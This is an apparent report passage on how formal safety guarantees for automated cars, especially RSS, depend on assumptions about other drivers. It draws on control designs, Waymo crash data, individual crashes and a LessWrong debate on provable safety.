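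These methods can fail when people suddenly change their behaviour. The drunk driver from the earlier example weaves half a metre to each side every six seconds, which never needs more than about 0.55 m/s² of sideways acceleration. A planner that relied on that movement alone would predict a fairly narrow area. If the driver then jerks the wheel and accelerates sideways at 3 m/s², the car will be about 1.2 m outside that area after one second. A driver who has been steady for ten minutes and then falls asleep is an even harder case, because the estimate is narrowest just before it fails.

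A developer could avoid this by using the estimate only to widen the normal behaviour envelope. The ego vehicle would then allow more room for a weaving driver and keep the same protection against a steady one. But it could never allow less room than normal, and being able to do so is the main attraction of these methods. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025), for example, is motivated by the concern that predictions covering every possible manoeuvre leave too little room to plan.

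Althoff and Magdici point out in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that probabilistic methods can predict the chance of a collision but can't prove that a manoeuvre avoids one.

One solution is to make the safety argument independent of any estimate of how other drivers will behave. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) describes a planner that expects other drivers to cooperate, for instance by letting the ego vehicle go first where two paths cross. It considers different types of driver and checks whether the real one is behaving as expected. A separate safety planner runs continuously alongside it. A wrong guess about the driver should then reduce comfort but not safety, provided that the safety planner's own assumptions hold.

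### Setting a budget for risk

Another approach is to allow small violations of a safety condition but limit how many can occur in a short time. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) applies this to a simulated car that has to keep 3 m away from pedestrians.

Let $h$ be the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus 3 m. The car may use up this margin, but the smaller it gets, the more slowly the car may use up the rest. At every step, the software calculates how far the planned movement exceeds this requirement or falls short of it. A step is good if it exceeds the requirement by at least $\delta$, and bad otherwise. If any $W$ steps in a row contain at most $M$ bad ones, the car stays safe as long as no bad step falls short by more than

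$$\bar{\nu} = \frac{\mu^M\left(1-\mu^{W-M}\right)}{1-\mu^M}\,\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is slightly less than 1 and depends on the length of a step. Chang and colleagues allow one bad step in five and set $\delta$ to 1, which gives a limit of 3.8. One bad step can therefore use up nearly everything that four good steps have gained. The proof says that if the car is at least 3 m from everyone at the start of the five steps, it will be at the end as well. It may come slightly closer in between.

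The car normally uses a relaxed controller that stays close to its planned route. When the budget runs out, it switches to a strict one, which considers many possible positions for the car and the pedestrians and limits the average danger in the worst 5% of cases. Chang and colleagues tested two versions. One switches as soon as the budget runs out, and the other waits until the relaxed controller also fails to find a solution. In the hardest scenario, there were three pedestrians and the car's estimate of their positions could be off by 5 m in each direction:

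| Controller | Runs without coming too close | Average closest distance | Average distance from the planned route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relaxed | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m |
| Always strict | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m |
| Switches when the budget runs out | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m |
| Also waits for a failed calculation | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m |

The switching versions kept most of the strict controller's safety without its long detours, and they needed less than half the computing time. In a related test, the strict controller was active for less than 3% of the steps. But over 300 runs, a 94% success rate means about 18 failures, compared with about 6 for the strict controller. A 96% success rate means about 12 failures, and the difference from the strict controller could then be due to chance.

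The relaxed controller's 67% makes the others look better than they should, because that controller treated the noisy position measurements as exact. The test also mainly involved uncertainty about where pedestrians are, so it provides little evidence about what happens when somebody suddenly does something the model excludes.

The proof assumes that the car starts in a safe position and that a suitable movement exists. The second assumption is doubtful because the calculation reported no solution in about 16% of steps, even in successful runs. However, it sometimes does this only because it runs out of time. Chang and colleagues describe the budget as preventive and warn that once the car is outside the safe set, switching controllers may not bring it back. If a driver crosses a solid line 30 m away, the car may leave that set before it has counted any bad steps.

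### Handing over to a backup controller

Switching to a stricter controller is an example of a more general design called the simplex architecture. It has a main controller, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor gives control to the backup while the backup can still keep the car safe, and returns it to the main controller when there is enough margin again. The developer only has to prove that the backup is safe and that the monitor switches in time, so the main controller can be as complicated as the developer likes, even a neural network that nobody fully understands.

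In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues proved that a version with two backups is safe. Their ego vehicle has to cross a multi-lane road and stop at a particular place on the shoulder.

| Controller | What it assumes about the other cars | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Main planner | Nothing the proof relies on | Nothing by itself |
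| First backup | They hold a constant speed | No collision, and the car reaches its stopping place |
| Second backup (ordinary RSS) | They may change speed, but don't hit the ego vehicle from behind | No collision with a car ahead |

If another driver speeds up or slows down, the first backup's assumption fails and ordinary RSS takes over. The car may then miss its stopping place but remains safe. Engineers call this graceful degradation, which is better than treating every broken assumption as an emergency. The monitor also needs a larger margin to hand control back than to take it away, because otherwise the controllers could alternate endlessly. To rule that out completely, Eberhart and colleagues limit the number of switches or the time in which they can occur.

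In simulation tests with a research planner from the carmaker Mazda as the main controller, the design had no collisions. In one run, the ego vehicle was speeding up to merge when a car ahead braked at 3 m/s² for half a second. The second backup took over and slowed down, then returned control to the first, which completed the merge. In another run, the car ahead braked for two seconds, which made the gap unusable. The ego vehicle merged behind a different car and still reached its stopping place.

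Braking at 3 m/s² breaks the first backup's assumption of constant speed, but it is far below the 8 m/s² used in earlier examples for RSS, the second backup. The simulations therefore show what happens when the first assumption fails, but not what happens when a car ahead brakes harder than RSS allows for, a case for which there is no third backup.

A backup can also fall short without causing a collision. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simulated car that learns its passengers' preferences under a safety supervisor. The supervisor intervened on 1.6% of the control steps during learning, and there were no collisions in 3,492 episodes of learning and evaluation. The researchers say this is not a formal guarantee, and it is still compatible with a collision in about one episode in 1,200. The car also exceeded its own motion limits on 106 steps, which the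 researchers attribute to the current fallback and supervisor.

A backup's proof applies only if the backup takes over while the situation is still safe. When a gap shrinks gradually, the monitor can switch to the backup just before the limit. But a car that swerves across a solid line can make the situation dangerous between two checks, and the backup then starts from a position that its proof doesn't cover. When the ego vehicle can no longer avoid a collision, Koschi and Althoff recommend switching to a reactive mode meant to make the impact less severe.

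## What do crashes involving driverless cars show about other people's driving?

Most of the tests described so far used simulations or recorded traffic. Driverless taxis provide evidence from real streets, where they encounter drunk, speeding and distracted drivers and have no human at the wheel to help. The best data come from Waymo, whose cars crash much less often than human drivers do. In most of their serious crashes, another driver hits the Waymo, often while it is stopped.

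### Waymo's figures

On 24 September 2026, Waymo updated its safety figures to cover all its driverless miles up to the end of June, a total of 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
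| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The figures include every crash, regardless of fault. They have barely changed since the previous release, Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which covered 220 million miles and reported a 94% reduction in serious crashes.

The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo had about three serious crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%.

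Waymo calculates its human benchmark by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drive in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, and it raises the injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It does not adjust for the time of day. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and people looking at their phones, so it measures how people actually drive rather than how well a careful person could.

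### A separate check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made their own comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Federal rules used to require companies to report even trivial contact, which human drivers rarely report. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would certainly or possibly have told the police about only 22% of them.

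By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall, although 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, so they had no occupants who could be injured.

Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in both comparisons, but the size of the difference depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate about 1.3. Their area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo's benchmark is weighted towards the streets its taxis use and adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, a tenth of the higher figure and about half of the lower one.

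### Fewer mistakes or better reactions?

Part of the reduction is unrelated to other drivers. An automated car has no drunk or texting driver, so it should cause fewer crashes. It is harder to tell whether it also avoids crashes that other people would otherwise have caused.

Suppose a car never made a mistake but was no better than the average driver at avoiding crashes caused by other people's mistakes. The human benchmark counts each crash between two vehicles twice, once for each vehicle. If one driver is to blame for each crash, this car would be in half as many two-vehicle crashes as the average driver, all caused by the other driver. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with those this imaginary car would have.

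| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Flawless car with average reactions | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | about 202 | 15 |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | about 85 | 88 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | about 34 | 12 |

At intersections, Waymo's cars did far better than the imaginary car, which suggests that they avoid many of the crashes that other drivers would otherwise cause by running red lights or turning across their path. In rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars did about as well as the imaginary car, as we would expect if they rarely hit anyone but other drivers hit them as often as those drivers hit each other.

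The calculation is rough, because both drivers make mistakes in some intersection crashes, so a flawless car would avoid more than half of all intersection crashes. The institute's figures give weaker support. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of side-impact and angle crashes was 61% lower, with a margin of error from 41% to 74%, so the true reduction could be the 50% that a flawless car with average reactions would achieve. However, their study covered less than a fifth of the mileage and included crashes without injuries.

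Rear-end crashes fit the same pattern. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often, but the margin of error ranges from 65% less often to 3% more often, so there may be no real difference.

A simulation study gives more direct evidence of compensation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

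Head-on crashes seem harder to avoid. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, and human drivers would have had about 13. The difference could be due to chance. This fits the earlier calculation that an ego vehicle can brake to a stop and still be hit by an oncoming car.

### Seventy-eight serious crashes

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. It sorts them by who hit whom, using the descriptions in Waymo's reports to the federal regulator. This report adds the last column of the table below, which gives the assumption that was broken in most of each group's crashes.

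| What happened | Crashes | Broken assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 | The driver behind keeps a safe distance |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 | Drivers keep clear of a stationary car |
| Another vehicle or a bicycle hit the Waymo's side at an intersection, or a car turned left across its path | 6 | Road users without priority yield |
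| An oncoming vehicle crossed into the Waymo's lane | 4 | Oncoming drivers keep to their side or brake |
| Two other vehicles collided and one then hit a moving Waymo | 2 | Other vehicles stay within their limits on movement |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 | None about the Waymo's own neighbours |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 | Varies |

In 24 of the 48 crashes from behind, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where it could have done little to avoid being hit. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, describes a similarly ordinary crash in August 2026, reporting that a driver in Denver ran into a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian and that police cited the driver for following too closely.

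The first five rows cover 72 crashes, but the Waymo did not necessarily drive well in all of them. In a couple of the rear-end crashes, it may have braked for something that wasn't there. In at least one other crash, it had stopped in a no-stopping zone.

In one of the four unclear cases, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot. In another, a cyclist hit a Waymo that had stopped in a crosswalk. In the third, another vehicle hit a Waymo that had braked for a dog. In the fourth, a Waymo hit a child near a school after braking from 17 to 6 mph. Understanding AI considers this the only crash in which a moving Waymo hit somebody and might bear some responsibility.

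One of the two crashes without contact shows that a stationary car can contribute to danger. After a routing error, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways stopped in the right lane of US 101, just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around it and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Under the distance rules in RSS, a stationary car would not be at fault, but most people would say that this one should not have been there.

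Federal data covering more companies show the same pattern. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The automated vehicle was the one in front in 97% of rear-end crashes, and it was stationary in about 60% of all crashes that happened while the system was driving. These shares do not show that people drive worse around automated cars, because a car that almost never hits anyone will be the one hit in nearly all of its rear-end crashes.

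### San Francisco, Tempe and Los Angeles

On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting in a queue in the middle of three lanes in San Francisco. According to Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9724*, a car stopped normally behind the Waymo. An SUV arrived at extreme speed and hit that car, which hit the Waymo. As the Waymo spun, the SUV struck its side, and the Waymo hit another car. One person in another vehicle died. NBC Bay Area's Bigad Shaban reported that this was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

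According to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Driver Charged with Manslaughter in Deadly SF Crash* (2025), the SUV was travelling at nearly 90 mph and had run red lights. The driver said it had accelerated on its own. He pleaded not guilty, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Honolulu Man Charged with Vehicular Manslaughter in Connection to Fatal Collision* (2025).

The crash violated the assumption that drivers approaching from behind leave enough room to stop. At 90 mph (40 m/s), a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 160 m to stop. The proof fails whether the driver or the SUV was at fault. The crash also shows a limit of checking vehicles two at a time. The driver directly behind the Waymo had stopped correctly, so a check of those two cars would have found nothing wrong until a third vehicle pushed them together.

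The Tempe crash happened just before 4 a.m. on 18 January 2026, when two Waymos were waiting at a red light. In Waymo's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13817*, a car approached at high speed on the wrong side of the road, ran a red light and hit a car that was crossing on green. The speeding car then hit both Waymos. FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymos involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested* reports that police arrested a 20-year-old on suspicion of drunk driving. The driver of the crossing car had life-threatening injuries, while the only passenger in the Waymo reported no injuries.

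The driver who ran the red light broke the crossing driver's assumption that others would stop for it. The Waymos were not crossing, so their safety depended on oncoming traffic keeping to its own side. They had already stopped, which is all the ordinary RSS rules for oncoming traffic require. Only an evasive manoeuvre could have helped, but they were waiting in a queue.

In Los Angeles in September 2026, an SUV crossed three lanes at high speed and drove against traffic towards a moving Waymo, according to the federal report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The Waymo began to slow down, but the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it backwards into a streetlight. In a similar crash in Atlanta the following month, which The Machine Record also documents, the Waymo had stopped completely before a speeding car hit it. Neither report mentions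 whether the Waymo had room to swerve.

Crashes like these limit how safe any car can be among human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues wanted at most one fatal accident in thirty billion miles. Waymo has driven less than 1% of that distance, and its cars have already been in at least two fatal accidents, the one in San Francisco and another in September 2025. In the second, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was thrown into the path of another car. In mixed traffic, the target is therefore realistic only for accidents that the automated car causes.

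### No comparable data for RSS

Waymo's results suggest that an automated car can compensate for many human errors, but they do not show whether a car that follows RSS would do equally well. In explaining its safety data, the company doesn't mention RSS, and says it compares its cars' collision avoidance with that of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the hazard.

No American operator that uses RSS has published comparable figures. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies other than Waymo do not release their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. China has a standard based on RSS, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. According to Understanding AI, Apollo Go, a Chinese driverless service, had announced more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026.

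Researchers could still check individual Waymo crashes against RSS if they knew how far away the other vehicle was when it broke an assumption, how fast it was moving, and whether the Waymo had a free lane. The public reports rarely include this information. The San Francisco report gives the SUV's speed only as "extreme".

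## Is a guarantee that depends on other drivers worth having?

The guarantee is worth having as a check on the ego vehicle's own decisions, but it is not an estimate of how safe the vehicle is. It has the form "if A, then no collision", where A stands for all the assumptions. The proof is valid whether or not A ever holds on real roads. To estimate how often people will get hurt, we also need to know how often A fails and what happens when it does, and we can't work out either by logic alone.

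### Two sources of risk

A fatal accident can happen while everyone else keeps to the assumptions, or after somebody has broken one. The total rate per hour of driving is therefore

$$R = R_{\text{own}} + f \times q,$$

where $R_{\text{own}}$ is the rate of fatal accidents while the assumptions hold, $f$ is how often an assumption fails, and $q$ is the share of those failures that end in a fatal accident. The RSS proof removes bad driving decisions from $R_{\text{own}}$. It gives no information about $f$, and it doesn't limit $q$, which depends on speed, spare braking and the unproved duty to evade.

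Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatality per billion hours. Suppose, for illustration, that an assumption failed once every 1,000 hours. It would fail a million times in a billion hours, and to meet the target, at most one of those failures could be fatal, even if the car made no mistakes of its own.

| Invented rate at which assumptions fail | Share that may be fatal if the target is one per billion hours | Share that may be fatal at the human average of one per million hours |
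|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Once in a million hours | 1 in 1,000 | All of them |

*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), written by two of the three people who proposed RSS, asks that an automated car go at least as long between failures as human drivers do on average. Because drunk and careless drivers lower that average, it also asks that the car eliminate "unreasonable risk" and that its developer be open about where the boundary lies. The first requirement is a thousand times less demanding than the old target, but if "failure" includes every harmful crash, it also counts crashes that other people cause.

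The value of $q$ differs greatly between kinds of failure. In de Gelder and Op den Camp's recordings, other vehicles cut in 4.7 times an hour. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours from all causes, so at most about one cut-in in 4.7 million is fatal. Meeting a wrong-way driver at speed is far rarer and far more likely to be fatal. A serious estimate would therefore multiply $f$ by $q$ for each kind of failure and add the results.

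$R_{\text{own}}$ isn't zero either, because tyres burst, software has bugs and sensors miss things. For sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three separate systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a real danger with probability $p$ and reports a false one with the same probability, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most $6cp^2$, where $c$ allows for two systems making the same mistake more often than chance would predict. With $p$ at one in 100,000, this bound is 0.6 in a billion if $c$ is 1, which meets the target, but 6 in a billion if $c$ is 10, which doesn't. A developer can at least test for shared mistakes and fit a better radar, but has no such control over other drivers.

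The target also changes meaning within the original paper, covering all fatalities in the introduction but only accidents that are the automated car's fault in the section on sensing. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, explicitly uses the narrower meaning, predicting a thousandfold improvement in collisions "caused by a properly engineered AV".

Suppose that half of a human driver's risk of a fatal accident comes from other people's mistakes, and that the ego vehicle avoids none of those accidents. Even if it caused only one fatal accident per billion hours itself, it would be involved in one about every two million hours. Someone who spent 300 hours a year in the car could expect a fatal accident once in about 6,700 years, instead of the 3.3 million years that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate from the one-in-a-billion target. This estimate is too pessimistic,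 since Waymo's record suggests that automated cars avoid many crashes that other people's mistakes would have caused. But passengers' risk would still fall by much less than a factor of a thousand.

### Comets and drunk drivers

Hasuo defends leaving some events out of the model, such as a comet strike that instantly stops the car in front, which lawyers would call an act of God. Nobody would hold the ego vehicle responsible for then hitting the wreck. Hasuo considers the same logic to apply to a crash after another driver's reckless cut-in, for which the ego vehicle isn't responsible either.

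The parallel between comets and drunk drivers holds for blame but not for safety, where the size of the excluded risk matters. Leaving comets out of an estimate of American traffic deaths wouldn't change it, but leaving out drunk drivers would omit 30% of the deaths. Hasuo doesn't suggest that the parallel extends to safety.

A developer can't dismiss the possibility that the car in front will stop instantly by pointing to the least likely cause, such as a comet strike. At 90 km/h, following at 89.5 m instead of 50.4 m would guard against such a stop. Nobody would accept the extra 39 m just for comets, but the same distance would help if the car in front stopped almost instantly because it hit a drunk driver coming the other way.

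Some events are more likely than a comet strike but less likely than meeting a drunk driver, and their risk depends on the circumstances. Koopman and colleagues imagine an icy valley in which the car ahead slides down one side and part of the way up the other. The ego vehicle slides out of control to the bottom, where the car ahead slides back and hits it. The researchers admit that this sounds extreme, but cars and even trucks do occasionally slide backwards down icy hills. It is reasonable to ignore this possibility on a warm summer day, when other road users would hardly tolerate a car leaving a kilometre's gap to allow for it, but not on a frozen hill.

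### The case for the guarantee

The proof is valuable because it covers errors too rare for testing to find. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worry about "butterfly effects", in which a seemingly innocent action leads to a crash much later. Shashua's example is an aggressive merge that makes the driver behind brake, swerve into another lane and hit somebody there. The RSS proof uses induction to rule out such chains as long as everyone stays inside the behaviour envelope.

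Test mileage can't do this yet. At 30 mph, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles amount to about 9 million hours. Even if its cars had caused no fatal accident in that time, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that they cause fewer than one in about 3 million hours. That limit is more than 300 times the target. A proof also remains valid after a change to the planning software, provided the new version obeys the rules.

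Another advantage is that outsiders can check the assumptions. In RSS, the hardest braking expected from other drivers is a number, so researchers can compare it with recorded traffic and argue that it is wrong. A neural network trained to drive also depends on how other people behave, but nobody can look up the equivalent limit.

Shashua invites critics to look for an accident in which RSS assigns blame differently from common sense. In 2017 he reported that Mobileye had found none among 37 types of crash, which cover 99.4% of the six million crashes in an American study. In a later guide to these crash types, Mobileye concedes that most people would blame both drivers in one case involving a red light, while RSS assigns blame to only one. Critics can find such disagreements because the rules are precise. But this only tests how a model assigns blame. Even if a model matched common sense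 for every type of crash, cars using it could still be in a great many crashes.

The guarantee also helps engineers see where the remaining risk lies. Koopman and colleagues decided against putting probability distributions into the RSS equations because they could lose much of the benefit of a formal proof. They also object to calling a value the worst case when it is only probably the worst, which "simply buries the problem". Their use of small regions keeps the proof separate from the probabilities.

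This separation lets a developer start cautiously. Koopman and colleagues suggest that new cars might drive below 20 km/h in many different circumstances, since at that speed they can stop quickly and collisions with pedestrians are rarely fatal. The developer could allow higher speeds in particular conditions after studying them. In the formula, low speed keeps $q$ small while $f$ is still uncertain.

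Finally, the rules can serve as a contract between manufacturers. Eberhart and colleagues explain that RSS treats each vehicle as a black box and imposes rules on its behaviour. One company's car could therefore rely on another's without either company revealing its software. This would become more valuable as automated cars became more common, but it does little about human drivers who don't know the rules.

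Hasuo calls proved rules "common assets of humankind" that people could use for decades, since a correct proof never needs to be withdrawn. But the numbers in the rules can go out of date. Koopman and colleagues point out that better tyres, upgraded brakes and a driver's leg strength can make a car brake harder than expected. The set of rules is also incomplete, because each driving scenario needs its own rules. Where no rule applies, Hasuo would have the car's ordinary controller drive on a best-effort basis, without a proof.

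### The case against it

Critics can reply that the proof covers the easier part of the problem. Any competent developer will make a car keep its distance and yield, but recognising everything on the road and coping with people who misbehave are harder. In 72 of the 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, somebody else ran into the Waymo or crossed its path. If the car's bad decisions account for a tenth of its remaining risk, a proof that eliminates them all removes only that tenth. This objection is stronger the better a car already drives, and weaker for a new developer with no record, whose car might still make many bad decisions.

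The word "provable" also makes it easy to read too much into the result. Mobileye divides failures into perception errors and errors in driving policy, the decisions the car makes once it knows what is around it. Its goal for driving policy is "zero events", or an infinite average time between failures. An event here is an accident the car causes, and under RSS a car that follows the rules never causes one.

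A car can therefore score zero whatever limits its developer chooses. At 90 km/h, a car that assumes nobody brakes harder than 4.8 m/s² and follows at 25 m would score zero, and so would one that assumes a limit of 8 m/s² and follows at 50.4 m, even though the first would hit hard-braking cars more often.

Mobileye argues that regulators should define the boundary of reasonable risk, because driving decisions have no clear right answer. On a residential street lined with parked cars, an automated car could drive slowly enough to stop for any child who rode out on a very fast electric bike, but it would block traffic. Leaving that choice to regulators is sensible, but the car's safety then depends on the limits they choose, while the guarantee of zero at-fault collisions stays the same whatever those limits are.

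Public descriptions of RSS rarely explain that its guarantee depends on other drivers. In *responsibility sensitive safety unwritten rules of the road*, Mobileye says it believes that any automated car following the five rules "will never cause an accident". Baumer and Saddan (2017), in *Intel Unveils Model for Safe Driverless Cars*, reported a plan for a vehicle "that won't cause accidents", and Electronic Design's *Formula Accounts for Fault in Self-Driving Vehicle Accidents* describes a state with "no risk" of the automated vehicle causing one. These claims are defensible if readers know what "cause" means in RSS, but a passenger is more likely to conclude that the car won't crash.

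Shashua denies that RSS is meant to protect manufacturers from liability. He points out that RSS requires a car to avoid a collision even when it has right of way, and lets it cross a solid line to do so. This is a fair answer to the charge about motives, but the guarantee could still mislead people.

The most serious objection is that the assumptions may fail just when the ego vehicle needs them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car ahead brakes hard ten times in 1,000 hours and exceeds the model's limit once. The braking assumption then holds throughout 999 of the 1,000 hours but fails in one of the ten emergencies. The safe distance hardly matters in the hours without an emergency. Real failures also cluster, since drunk drivers are more common at night and ice affects several cars at once. Developers should therefore measure the guarantee's reliability per emergency instead of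 per hour.

### The LessWrong debate

David Manheim raised many of these issues in a 2024 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The post was meant to answer sceptics who think proofs of safety are useless for AI systems that operate among people. Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, proposed building a car's safety in layers. The lowest layer is an operating-system core that programmers have proved free of certain bugs. Above it are sensors with known failure rates, and then RSS for the driving decisions. A neural network could do the driving, while simple, verified code blocked any command that broke the rules.

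Manheim originally wrote that if other cars followed the law, cars obeying RSS would provably "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". A commenter named Oliver called this a total misrepresentation because, even if every sensor worked, the road could be more slippery than the car had estimated, or the software could misread the road layout. Oliver also complained that RSS didn't mention pedestrians.

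Manheim pointed out that the complaint about pedestrians was wrong. The RSS paper gives pedestrians routes, priority and limits on movement, as it does for cars. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second, with acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². The person could move 50 cm before stopping, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around them.

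Oliver conceded that the paper covers pedestrians, but correctly objected that it assumes they follow RSS too. This matters because a child who accelerates at 2 m/s² and keeps running leaves the 50 cm circle after 0.7 seconds.

Oliver mainly objected that RSS proves the absence of accidents only in a toy world. Oliver thought the central difficulty for provably safe AI was getting from that world to real roads, and that the post had passed over it. When Manheim answered that the claim was only about causing accidents, Oliver replied that neither of them inherently cared about responsibility, and that the point of the post had been to prove certain outcomes impossible. Manheim then changed "have" to "cause" in the post, and argued that safety among other people can't mean that no harm ever occurs, since only a "universal dictator" with control over everything could ensure that. The amended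 post also makes exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, illegal acts, and acts of God such as meteors.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argued more generally that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Safety engineers are good at handling known hazards, such as brakes with a measured failure rate. But a car on public roads will also meet things unlike anything in its training data. To respond cautiously, it must first recognise that they are new, which Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee. Predicting movement raises the same problem, because the car has to deal with toddlers, kangaroos and new kinds of scooter.

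Manheim accepted this as a general claim, but denied that it affected the narrower task of designing cars that don't cause accidents. He compared such cars to software that is provably secure against technical attacks even though a criminal can still trick an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety if the stated assumptions hold. Manheim liked the idea and added the phrase to the title.

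Oliver's criticism shows that the original sentence is wrong, and even the corrected version is too strong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list hardware failures, software bugs and sensing mistakes among the ways a car could still cause an accident. Changing "have" to "cause" also raises the question of what counts as a cause. Another commenter asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city should have salted, and RSS has no rule for the city.

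Manheim is right that a car can drive safely and still be hit, as the example of the boxed-in car shows. But Oliver had asked only that a sentence about having accidents be true, not for a world without harm. The toy-world objection also holds, although it applies to every engineering model. It justifies measuring how far the model differs from real traffic, but not discarding the proof.

Dietterich's argument applies more widely than Manheim allowed. If the car fails to recognise a new kind of scooter and hits it, the accident is the car's fault under RSS, because sensing mistakes count against the car. So in an open world, even the narrow claim that the car never causes an accident may not hold.

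Manheim also misread RSS in two places. He told another commenter that the guarantee of not being at fault doesn't generally require the rule about avoiding crashes when possible. But in the full model, a car that could have made a legal evasive manoeuvre and didn't is responsible for the crash. He also hoped that a car facing a speeding oncoming driver would get out of the way even if it hit a stationary object or another car, as long as this reduced the damage. According to Shashua, RSS doesn't allow a car to choose a lesser collision, because it might misjudge the severity, for instance by missing a baby in the back seat of the other car. Society could add such an exception, but RSS leaves it out.

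The most useful results of the debate are Dietterich's phrase and his proposal to measure progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. But the size of an assumption is only part of what matters. A developer who raises the front car's assumed braking limit from 8 to 10 m/s² has shrunk an assumption, but the car must then follow about 8 m farther back at 90 km/h. Another developer might leave the limit alone and save more lives by improving how the car reacts when the one in front brakes harder than that.
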